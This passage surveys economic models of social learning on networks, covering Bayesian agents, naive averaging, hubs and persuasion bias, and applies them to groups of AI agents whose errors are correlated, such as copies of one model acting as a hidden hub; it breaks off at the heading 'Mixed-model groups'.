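A planner who could dictate how agents respond to their signals would succeed. An operator who writes the instructions for a team of AI agents may be closer to that position than a government that informs citizens.

### How many signals a belief is worth

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, measure wasted information in units of signals. In their model, agents act once each, in order. Each agent receives a Gaussian signal (one with bell-shaped noise) about which of two states is true, then announces its exact belief. Every agent knows the whole graph. Because agents announce their exact beliefs, cascades can't occur, so any waste comes from the graph.

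Under these assumptions, agent i's belief is exactly as accurate as if it had seen rᵢ independent signals, where rᵢ need not be a whole number. Aggregative efficiency is the share of all signals that agents effectively use in the long run, defined as the limit of rᵢ/i as i grows. In a chain it is 1, because each stated belief summarizes all the signals so far.

An agent learns less when the agents it observes share a predecessor it can't see. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both see agent 1, and agent 4 sees agents 2 and 3. If agent 4 also sees agent 1, it can recover all four signals by adding the log-odds of agents 2 and 3 and subtracting those of agent 1, whose signal would otherwise be counted twice. If it can't see agent 1, giving both reports full weight counts agent 1's signal twice, but giving them less weight undervalues agents 2 and 3's own signals. The best compromise is a weight of 2/3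 on each report, which makes agent 4's belief worth 11/3 signals instead of 4.

The loss is much larger when many agents share a source. Suppose seven agents see one hub, and a lead sees those seven but not the hub. The lead's belief is worth 4.5 signals, although the group has nine. Without the hub, it would be worth eight. With 100 agents in the middle instead of seven, it is worth 4.96, and it never reaches five however many there are. If one signal alone is right with probability 0.65, the lead in the group of nine is right with probability 0.79, against 0.88 if it could also see the hub. Correct reasoning therefore doesn't always make a hub harmless, because the agents downstream also need some way to subtract its influence.

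Dasaratha and He extend this to agents who arrive in generations of K. Suppose each agent sees d members of the previous generation and every pair in a generation has c sources in common. In the long run, each generation then adds

1 + (d² − d) / (d² − d + c)

signals to what agents know, which is never more than two. If everyone sees the whole previous generation, the figure is 2 − 1/K, so a generation of ten adds 1.9 signals and wastes the other 8.1. Seeing several past generations helps little, since the gain stays below four signals per generation however far back agents look. In simulations with 100 agents per generation and randomly drawn links, no agent gained more than two signals in any generation after the 42nd.

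Agents can recover nearly all of this lost efficiency by passing on a little raw evidence. If each agent sees all the beliefs of the previous generation and one member's private signal, aggregative efficiency rises to 1. The agent subtracts that signal from the member's belief, which leaves the information that the whole previous generation had in common.

Another remedy is to divide the workers into silos that don't see each other, and let one executive per generation see them all. With eight workers in each generation, the long-run gains are as follows:

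| Silos | Signals a worker gains per generation | Signals the executive gains per generation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One of eight | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Two of four | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Four of two | 1.5 | 6 |
| Eight of one | 1 | 8 |

The executive gains most when the workers learn least from each other. An operator who uses only the lead agent's answer would accept the loss of learning among the workers.

### When agents answer repeatedly

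AI agents often answer more than once and look up new evidence in between. Several economists model this by giving each agent a new private signal every round. Each agent would then eventually learn the truth even alone, so observing others can affect only how fast it learns. After t rounds, an agent's probability of error is roughly e^(−rt), where r is its learning rate. If n agents shared independent signals of equal quality, each would learn n times as fast as one agent on its own.

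Agents who see only each other's actions gain far less. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) explains why by contradiction. Suppose agents learned much faster than their own signals allow. The evidence in their neighbours' actions would soon outweigh their private signals, so they would ignore those signals and follow the actions. But an action that doesn't depend on a private signal adds no evidence, so the actions could not have kept improving at that rate. If signals are right with probability 0.9, a thousand agents learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and at least 99% of the evidence goes unused.

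*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) proves a similar limit for agents who all see each other. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that this limit holds even if agents aren't rational. The last column of the table gives each limit for the outage example, where every agent gets a new log file in every round.

| Result | Graph | Signals | Agents | Most they can gain, as a multiple of the speed of one agent alone |
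| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Harel and colleagues | Complete | Two states; independent | Bayesian, and concerned only with the current round | 3.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | Any in which information can travel from each agent to every other | Independent and of bounded strength | Bayesian, with any degree of patience | 26 |
| Brandl | Any | Of bounded strength; independent between rounds but not necessarily between agents | Any rule whatever | 3.9, for the slowest agent |

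Harel and colleagues call a long run of agreement on the wrong answer "rational groupthink". If early signals mislead the group, an agent needs strong private evidence to dissent, and it needs more each round because continued agreement is itself evidence for the group's answer. If the run lasts long enough, each agent's own signals almost certainly point to the right answer, but no agent acts on them.

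In one version of the model, the agents' Gaussian signals become weaker as the group grows, so the total evidence per round stays the same. If the agents pooled their signals, they would be right with probability 0.84 after one round and 0.98 after four. If the group is very large and agents see only each other's actions, they almost certainly all choose the first round's majority action from the second round on, for any fixed number of rounds, so their accuracy stays at or below 0.84.

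Brandl's result concerns the slowest agent because some agents can always learn quickly if others sacrifice their own learning. If half the agents report only their latest signal, the other half can combine the reports, but the reporters never improve. In a large group with independent signals, a designer who wants everyone to learn can come close to the limit by having each agent follow its own signals when they clearly favour one answer, and otherwise repeat the most popular answer of the previous round.

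The barrier exists because one action must serve as both a decision and a message. Brandl notes that it disappears if two answers are equally right in each state, since an agent can then report its signal by choosing between them. AI agents that attach their evidence to their answers can avoid the barrier in the same way. But if rational agents see their neighbours' signals and don't forward them, learning is still limited, because its rate depends on the largest number of agents that anyone sees, not on the size of the group.

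### Graphs on which a few agents can't dominate

If each agent receives only one signal, at the start, later rounds bring no new evidence, and the group can learn only by pooling those initial signals. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, study agents who repeatedly announce their best guess about which of two states is true. They assume that private beliefs vary continuously, so exact ties don't occur. On any connected graph where observation is mutual, the probability that all agents settle on the truth tends to 1 as the group grows, even if signals are weak.

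The log files don't meet the continuity condition, but a star of nine agents illustrates the benefit of mutual observation. Each agent first answers from its own file. The hub then sees all the answers and adopts the majority answer, and in the third round the other agents copy the hub. All nine are then right with probability 0.83, the highest that nine files allow.

The result can fail if the hub doesn't observe the agents who observe it. Mossel and colleagues describe a royal family of five who all see each other, and a large public whose members each see the royals and their own immediate neighbours. Only one royal sees a member of the public, and sees only one. If weak signals mislead all five royals at the start, the public follows them. In the log-file example, the probability of this is about 0.005, however large the public is.

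Patient agents need a stricter condition on the graph, because they may choose a worse answer now to learn more later. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2012) calls a graph "egalitarian" if no agent observes more than d others and, whenever agent A observes agent B, information from A can reach B within L steps. For fixed d and L, agents on large connected egalitarian graphs almost always learn the correct answer in every equilibrium.

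A graph with mutual observation can fail this test if one agent sees everyone. In an example with a "mad king", a large population sees only the king. The king also sees a small court and a regent, who sees a larger bureaucracy, so the king's answers come to reflect evidence that the people lack. He threatens to stop passing on what he learns if anyone deviates from a prescribed answer. The people comply, so their signals are lost. Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the king would have reason to carry out the threat. Agents who care only about the present round would ignore the threat and learn.

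### Two limits on the Bayesian ideal

Apart from Brandl's limit, which holds whatever rule agents follow, these results assume that agents know how reliable signals are. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz relax this assumption in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Two agents watch the same endless sequence of signals about two possible states, but each is unsure how often a signal points to the true one. If 60% of the log files point to yes, the agents learn this frequency exactly but may still disagree on what it means. One may think a 60% share is ten times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, while the other thinks it only twice as likely, and more files don't resolve this disagreement.

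If each agent considers every frequency possible in either state, neither becomes certain of the truth, and they generally continue to disagree. As their uncertainty about reliability shrinks toward zero, the disagreement vanishes too if their beliefs about reliability have thin tails. Substantial disagreement can persist if the tails are thick, so that large deviations from the expected frequency remain fairly plausible.

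The other limit is computational. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who each receive one signal and then repeatedly announce an answer or a belief. Working out the right announcement is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. When agents announce yes-or-no answers, the problem is NP-hard by the third round, even if each signal is also a yes or no.

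Approximating the correct belief doesn't avoid the difficulty. The proof encodes a hard graph problem in the observation graph, so that the correct belief is almost certainly yes in one case and almost certainly no in the other. Even a rough approximation would have to tell the two cases apart, which is the hard part. But this is a worst-case result, and Hązła and colleagues don't claim that such graphs are common. Efficient methods exist when each agent also sees everyone its sources see. Small groups are easy too, since nine log files have only 512 possible combinations. Dasaratha and He also have an efficient method for any graph in their model, where agents speak once and signals are Gaussian.

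### Seeing other people's choices

Agents that can't process all the evidence perfectly may gain from seeing what others made of it. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) tested this with 606 people. In each game, participants spent 20 rounds guessing whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. After every guess, each participant saw a ball drawn from the urn. The ball matched the majority colour with probability 0.6. Some participants saw only their own draws. Others also saw their group's past guesses, its draws, or both.

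People who saw seven others' guesses did better by round 13 than isolated people did by round 20. Those who saw the draws instead of the guesses did better still. When participants saw only guesses, groups of eight were no more accurate than groups of four, although Bayesian agents would have reached an accuracy of 0.90 in groups of eight and 0.86 in groups of four by the last round. When participants saw both draws and guesses, groups of eight were correct about 10 percentage points more often than groups of four.

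A Bayesian agent who has seen all the draws gains nothing from other people's guesses, and treating them as new evidence would be double counting. Yet people who saw both the draws and the guesses were right about 5 percentage points more often than people who saw only the draws. They relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green draws were close, which is when people most often misjudged the majority. In those cases, they chose the colour that the draws favoured 79% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw only the draws.

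## Why agents that average are misled by a hub

Computing the Bayesian answer on a large graph can be impractical, so economists also study agents that follow simpler rules. The best known is naive averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a fixed weighted average of the beliefs it sees, usually including its own. The agent ignores where those beliefs came from, so a signal that reaches it by several routes counts several times. This can waste most of the group's evidence on a graph with a hub, though it may do no harm on a graph without one.

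### From a graph to influence weights

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the rule as a matrix T. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's belief, and each row adds up to 1. If p(t) is the list of beliefs after t rounds, then

p(t) = T p(t − 1), and so p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

Beliefs settle on one shared value if information can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief. Without the second condition, beliefs may never settle. For instance, two agents who each adopt the other's belief will swap beliefs forever.

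The shared value is a weighted average of the initial beliefs, and the weights in that average are the influence weights, s. To find them, suppose the process started one round later, from T p(0) instead of p(0). The group would end up in the same place, so s p(0) = s T p(0) whatever the initial beliefs were. This requires

s = s T.

The influence weights are therefore the stationary distribution of T, the only weights that sum to 1 and stay the same when multiplied by T. For agent j, this means sⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢTᵢⱼ, so an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents give it a lot of weight.

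When observation is mutual and each agent gives equal weight to every belief it averages, an agent's influence weight is the number of beliefs it averages divided by the total of those numbers across the group.

Golub and Jackson assume that each initial belief equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. They call a growing group "wise" if its final beliefs converge to the truth, and prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight, s_max, tends to zero. This is because the sum of the squared weights lies between s_max² and s_max, so its reciprocal, the effective sample size, lies between 1/s_max and 1/s_max². The effective sample size therefore grows without limit as s_max tends to zero, but if one agent keeps a third of the influence, it can never exceed nine independent signals, however large the group becomes.

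### The star, round by round

Suppose the nine investigators form a star, and each gives equal weight to its own belief and to every belief it sees. The hub averages nine beliefs and each outer agent averages two, for a total of 9 + 8 × 2 = 25. The hub's influence weight is 9/25, or 0.36, and each outer agent's is 2/25, or 0.08. The squared weights sum to 0.181, so the effective sample size is 1/0.181, or about 5.5. On a ring, every agent averages three beliefs, so each influence weight is 1/9 and the effective sample size is 9.

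In a star, the hub's estimate gets worse in the second round. In the first round, the hub averages all nine signals equally, which gives the best estimate the evidence allows, while each outer agent moves halfway toward the hub's signal. When the hub averages again, its own original signal makes up half of eight of the nine beliefs it combines. The weight of that signal in the hub's belief rises from 0.11 to 0.46, and the belief's effective sample size drops from 9 to 4.1. Later rounds recover only part of the loss.

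Adding agents hardly helps. In a star of n agents, the hub's influence weight is n/(3n − 2), which falls toward 1/3 but never reaches it. The effective sample size is

N_eff = (3n − 2)² / (n² + 4n − 4),

which is 8.5 for a hundred agents and never exceeds 9.

On a yes-or-no question, a larger star can even be less accurate than a smaller one. Suppose the agents average their probabilities and answer yes if the result is above one half. With the log files, nine agents are right with probability 0.83 on a ring and 0.71 in a star. As the star grows, its accuracy falls toward 0.65, the accuracy of a single file. When the hub's file is misleading, about 65% of the outer agents hold correct files, but they have only two thirds of the influence. The right answer therefore gets about 43% of the weight, and the group answers wrongly. In a large star, the outer agents can outvote a mistaken hub only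 if each file is right more than three quarters of the time.

### The same star with Bayesian agents

Bayesian agents in the same star can instead pass around labelled evidence. In the first round, the outer agents send their files to the hub. In the second, the hub forwards all nine files, each labelled with the agent that found it. Every agent then has all the evidence, and the group is right with probability 0.83. In a star of 101 agents, every agent's accuracy is above 0.99 after the same two rounds, compared with about 0.65 under averaging.

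Bayesian agents who know the graph can avoid counting a signal twice, even without labels. After the first round of averaging, an outer agent's belief is halfway between its own signal and the hub's. The hub can double that belief and subtract its own signal, which leaves the outer agent's signal. An averaging agent can't make this correction because it would have to give its own earlier belief a negative weight.

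The same ability to correct for an over-observed agent is why a royal family doesn't prevent learning in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

### Attention given and attention received

Averaging agents can also live with a hub if their weights are right. Golub and Jackson analyse a star in which each outer agent gives the hub a weight a and keeps the rest for itself, while the hub gives the outer agents a total weight b. The hub's influence weight is then

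a / (a + b).

In the star of nine, each outer agent gives the hub a weight of a = 1/2, and the hub gives the outer agents a combined weight of b = 8/9, so the hub's influence is again 0.36. Lowering a does not reduce that influence if b falls by at least the same proportion. When both are 0.01, for example, the hub has half of the total influence. But if the outer agents lower a to 1/9 while b stays at 8/9, the hub's influence falls to 1/9 and the effective sample size returns to 9.

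However, beliefs converge more slowly. The gap between two outer agents' beliefs shrinks by a ninth in each round instead of by half, so it takes 40 rounds instead of seven to fall below 1% of its original size.

Counting how many agents observe each agent can miss a dominant one. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, agents stand in a line and listen mostly to the agent ahead of them. Suppose each gives a weight of 3/4 to the agent ahead and 1/4 to the agent behind, and the first agent, with nobody ahead, gives the 3/4 to itself. Only one other agent observes the first, yet in a long line the first has about two thirds of the influence, and the group's estimate is about as accurate as the average of two independent signals.

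Conversely, an agent with many arrows may have little influence if the rest of the network is large enough. Suppose 10,000 agents each average ten beliefs, and observation is mutual with equal weights. A hub that averages 500 beliefs then has an influence weight of only 0.5%. Golub and Jackson conclude that a society whose segments each have their own leaders can still be wise if there is some connection between the segments. In general, they require that no small group receives far more attention than it gives, and that small groups don't confine their attention to a narrow part of society.

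Quick agreement doesn't show that a group has used its evidence well. Agents agree after one round whether they all give their full weight to one agent or give equal weight to everyone, but in the first case their shared estimate uses only that agent's signal, while in the second it uses all the signals.

### Royal families and persuasion bias

Bala and Goyal's royal family causes a different kind of error. In their 1998 model, agents choose actions repeatedly and see the payoffs of the people they observe, but don't infer what those people have seen elsewhere. If the royals have bad luck with the better action early on, everyone who watches them may abandon it, and nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Golub and Jackson explain that agents can avoid this if, for each action, someone is confident enough to keep trying it and the results can reach everyone else.

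Agents that average their initial beliefs have no such remedy, because no new evidence arrives. Golub and Jackson prove that a growing group can't be wise if it contains a "prominent" family of limited size. A family is prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some fixed share of their attention, directly or through others. This is a much weaker requirement than being excessively influential, which requires that infinitely many agents see only that group. Averaging agents are therefore easier to mislead than Bayesian ones. If every other agent gives a hub a tenth of its attention, the hub's influence weight can't fall below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, however many agents join.

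*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls the underlying mistake "persuasion bias", the failure to account for possible repetition in what one hears. This bias makes an agent's influence depend on how well connected it is as well as how accurate it is. The first round of averaging can be correct, because Bayes' rule requires agents to weight initial signals by their precision if those signals are independent and normally distributed. Agents go wrong when they keep using the same weights after their beliefs have come to draw on the same signals.

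DeMarzo and colleagues also predict that opinions on many separate issues will line up along a single "left-right" spectrum. Because the same matrix governs every issue, the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement is the same on all of them, and eventually only that pattern remains.

These results assume that everyone starts with a signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines groups in which many members start without one and adopt the opinions that reach them. A signal's final weight then depends on how much of the network it reaches first and how well connected that part is. As a result, averaging may use only a fraction of the evidence, even on a graph where it would otherwise use all of it.

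### Naive inference along a line

Agents who act once, in order, can make a similar mistake. The economists Eyster and Rabin studied agents who assume that everyone before them acted on private information alone. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) extends this to any observation graph. Each agent states its exact belief, and later agents treat every belief they see as one independent signal. An agent's log-odds are then the log-odds of its own signal plus those of every belief it sees, so each signal counts once for every path by which it reaches the agent.

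If nine agents each see the full history and add up log-odds, the ninth counts the first signal 128 times, the second 64 times, the third 32 times and so on down to once each for the last two. The first signal then counts as much as the other eight together. Suppose the signals are log files, and the first two point to yes and the other seven to no. Someone with all nine files would put the probability of no at 0.96, but the ninth agent gives odds of more than 10³⁴ to one in favour of yes. Naive averaging can also lead a group to the wrong answer, but it can't produce this false confidence, because an average is never more extreme than the most extreme belief that goes into it.

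The table gives the effective sample size of the last agent's belief when agents state exact beliefs and know how strong their own signals are. The Bayesian agents also know the graph.

| Graph | Nine Bayesian agents | Nine naive agents | Limit for naive agents as the group grows |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Each sees only the agent just before it | 9 | 9 | None |
| Each sees agent 1 and the agent just before it | 9 | 3.6 | 4 |
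| Each sees every earlier agent | 9 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Seven see a hub, and a lead sees the seven | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Seven see a hub, and a lead sees the seven and the hub | 9 | 3.6 | 4 |

In a chain, each signal has only one path to the last agent, so naive agents lose nothing. If every agent also sees agent 1, Bayesian agents still use all the evidence, but naive agents give agent 1 half of the total weight, however long the chain is. The last two rows differ only in whether the lead sees the hub. Seeing it doubles the evidence a Bayesian lead can use, but a naive lead counts the hub once more and does slightly worse.

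Dasaratha and He prove that naive agents learn the truth in the long run only if every agent's share of the paths tends to zero, which rules out most common models of social networks. They also show that naive agents in denser graphs more often end up certain of the wrong answer. Suppose each signal is right with probability 0.84, and each agent multiplies every earlier agent's log-odds by q, which stands in for the chance of seeing that agent. The effective sample size then tends to (q + 2)/q. For q = 1/4 this is 9, and the group goes wrong about 0.1% of the time. For q = 3/4 it is 3.7, and the group goes wrong about 2.8% of the time.

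They tested this prediction on people guessing in lines of 40, using 130 sparse and 130 dense networks. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing each predecessor's guess in the sparse networks and a 75% chance in the dense ones, and everyone knew this. In the sparse networks, the last eight people guessed correctly 12.6% more often than people who saw no one else's guesses. In the dense networks, the gain was only 5.7%. The rational model doesn't predict this gap. But averaged over all 40 people, density made no significant difference, because the early guessers did better in the dense networks.

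### Between averaging and Bayes

Repeated overcounting is less of a problem if averaging agents keep finding new evidence. *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2017) studies agents who get a new private signal every round and apply Bayes' rule to it correctly. But these agents have "imperfect recall" about others' beliefs. They treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a complete summary of what those neighbours know and ignore how the beliefs arose.

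The DeGroot rule and a rule that takes weighted sums of log-odds both fit this description. Under either rule, agents learn the truth in the long run if four conditions hold. Their signals must together be informative enough, and information must be able to travel from every agent to every other. Agents must not reduce the weight they give their neighbours too quickly, and an agent whose neighbours all hold the same belief must adopt that belief ("unanimity").

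Unanimity can make an agent underuse its neighbours' evidence. If two neighbours each report a probability of 0.78, the agent stays at 0.78, even if they read different files and the right answer is 0.92. But an agent that always moves to 0.92 counts repeated evidence as new. Molavi and colleagues prove that if agents amplify shared beliefs in this way, each round reinforces the group's early leanings, and the group has some chance of becoming certain of a falsehood. If agents instead move to a weaker belief than the one their neighbours share, they keep discarding old evidence and stay uncertain forever.

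When these conditions hold, a hub's first signal doesn't decide the outcome, because new evidence eventually outweighs it. The hub still affects how fast the group learns, because each signal contributes in proportion to the influence of the agent who receives it. Suppose the nine agents in the star combine log-odds with the same fixed weights as before, and only one of them keeps finding new log files. The group's log-odds grow 4.5 times as fast when that agent is the hub as when it is an outer agent.

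### Which rule people follow

In their 2010 survey, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to choose between the rules of thumb. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri compared averaging with Bayesian reasoning in experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Each participant received a private signal about which of two states was true and guessed the state. In each of several later rounds, participants saw their network neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

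Chandrasekhar and colleagues assumed that each person was one of two types. Bayesian types reason correctly but don't know which type the others are. DeGroot types follow the majority of the guesses they saw in the previous round. The best-fitting mixture had 10% Bayesian types among the villagers and 50% among the students. These shares depend on the two-type assumption, but the gap suggests that a graph that works for one population may fail for another.

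The graph may also affect how people reason. Dasaratha and He describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people who saw all earlier choices behaved more like rational agents than naive ones. On a more complicated graph, where four people moved at a time, the naive model matched more of the choices. People there rarely moved against a source to cancel out repetition, the correction that the Bayesian hub in the star has to make.

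### Hubs in human groups

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,360 people that Becker, Brackbill and Centola published in 2017. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. In 26 networks of 40 people, they answered once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average of their neighbours' estimates. Everyone had the same number of neighbours in 13 of the networks, while in the other 13 one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. The remaining 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

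In the networks without a hub, the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. Equal-weight averaging would have left the mean unchanged. The mean improved because people whose first estimates were accurate revised them less, which gave them more influence. Among people who revised alone, the average person's error fell by only 3% and the group's mean didn't improve.

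In the networks with a hub, the group's mean became no more accurate overall. It moved toward the hub's first estimate, whether or not that was an improvement. The change in the mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the distance between the hub's estimate and the group's initial mean. When the hub's estimate lay in the direction of the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%; otherwise, it rose by 19%. These results are close to what naive averaging predicts. But participants knew nothing about the network they were in, so even a perfect Bayesian could not have discounted the hub. The experiment can't show whether people would discount the hub if they knew the network.

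*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed this experiment and three others, with 2,885 participants in all. Concentrated influence tended to reduce error when the initial estimates had a heavy tail, with a few people guessing far too high, and increase it otherwise. Suppose the truth is 100, and 39 people guess exactly that while one guesses 10,000. The mean is 348. If one of the 39 is a hub with a third of the influence and all 40 share the rest equally, the group's estimate falls to 265.

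The benefit depends on who the hub is. If it is the person who guessed 10,000, the group's estimate rises to 3,565. In their theory, Almaatouq and colleagues count how often a hub brings the group closer to the truth, not how large the errors are when it doesn't. They note that a different measure of success can change which structure looks better. Their reanalysis also depends on the assumption that influence in any group becomes more concentrated once its members interact. The finding matters most for estimates with no upper limit, because a single vote on a yes-or-no question can't be extreme.

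## Whether AI agents bring independent and decisive evidence

Theorem 2 assumes that agents' signals are independent given the truth, and that some are strong enough to overturn any consensus. AI agents can violate both assumptions. Different models often make the same mistake, copies of one model do so even more often, and a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. But agents that read different documents or run different tests can bring independent evidence even if they share a model, and some of that evidence can be close to conclusive.

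### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. One public leaderboard had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

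Two models may choose the same wrong option just because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's matching errors with how often other models choose the same option. The reason models make the same error matters less when a group votes, because a tempting option can still mislead the majority.

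Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) later measured the correlation between errors directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.20. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three versions of Google's Gemini did.

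Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Question difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may miss questions that are hard only for models.

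The correlations can be even higher when models give numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests rough numerical estimates and reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation between forecasts is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

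The overlap may be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. But the study measures agreement, not error, and can't separate the effect of newer models from that of more capable ones.

### What a correlation does to the size of a group

The table applies the earlier formula for effective sample size, with its ceiling of 1/r, to the measured correlations.

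| Group | Correlation | Effective sample size | Ceiling with unlimited agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Five small models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.206 | 3.5 for 10 judges | 4.9 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.2 for 9 judges | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 for 3 judges | 1.8 |
| Different small models, numerical estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.591 | 1.7 for 30 estimates | 1.7 |
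| One small model sampled repeatedly, same task | 0.906 | 1.1 for 30 estimates | 1.1 |

These ceilings apply to averages. For votes, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a different limit. In their model, each agent's judgment combines a factor common to all agents with noise of its own, and the agent votes yes or no depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. The latent correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common factor. If each agent is right with probability p, above one half, the majority of an endless group is wrong with probability

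Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Li and Hai collected votes from 28 models on facts, mathematics, code and common misconceptions. The error correlation ρ between open models from different families was about 0.6. If the outage investigators' errors were this correlated, and each investigator was right with probability 0.65, the majority vote of even an infinitely large group would be right with probability only 0.69. With independent errors, the majority vote of nine such investigators would be right with probability 0.83. Li and Hai also prove that if ρ is positive whichever answer is true, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate all error.

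### One model as a hidden hub

Extra copies of one model often add almost nothing when they all work from the same material. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy.

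A model that runs many agents acts as a hidden hub. Suppose agent i makes an error eᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c is the same for every copy and the uᵢ are independent. If wᵢ is the agent's influence weight, the group's error is

Σ wᵢeᵢ = c + Σ wᵢuᵢ,

because the weights add up to 1. Changing the graph changes the weights, which affects only the second term. The shared error c remains in full. It is as if every agent had read the same misleading report before starting work, from a source that doesn't appear in the graph.

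With a correlation of 0.7, nine copies on an even graph have an effective sample size of 1.36, and the shared error c accounts for 95% of the variance of the group's error. If one agent is also a visible hub with half of the influence, the effective sample size falls only to 1.27. With independent errors, the same hub would reduce it from 9 to 3.6. Removing the visible hub therefore helps little when the errors are correlated, because the copies still share the errors of the hub model.

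Adding copies doesn't remove the shared error either, as *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) shows mathematically for trading agents. Bayesian agents who know about the hidden hub can lower their confidence to the right level, but they can't subtract the hub's error as they would a visible hub's signal, because no agent reports that error separately.

Operators can make copies behave more differently, but the benefit is limited. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell slightly. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. Giving the copies roles such as sceptic or domain expert lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear change in accuracy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) finds that assigning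 different reasoning strategies to copies doesn't help in competition mathematics.

Training may cause some of the overlap. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to give responses that raters prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. But when Hossain and colleagues used a different method to train three small models as judges, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

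### Same model, different evidence

In these experiments, all the agents answered the same questions from the same material. The correlations therefore measure how similarly models interpret a question, not whether agents with separate sources would bring the same evidence.

If nine different models all read one log file that is right with probability 0.65, no combination of their answers can be right more often than that. If nine copies of one model each correctly read a different, equally reliable log file, their majority is right with probability 0.83. A shared flaw in reading reduces this advantage without removing it. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the model misreads a term that appears in all nine files and so draws the opposite conclusion from each, the majority is right with probability 0.80.

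Agents that share weights can still add evidence by making separate observations, but they may misinterpret it in the same way. That risk depends on how much interpretation the evidence needs. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system of 21 agents that build investment portfolios, and warns that if they all use one model, their apparent variety may conceal "a single hidden bet". But the agents build the portfolios by calling different deterministic programs, whose results differ whichever model calls them. The paper therefore locates the risk mainly in the step where language models judge the results, though it argues this from the system's design and does not measure it.

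Separate tools must also reach separate sources. Nine agents that search the web independently and open the same page have one observation between them.

### Mixed-model groups

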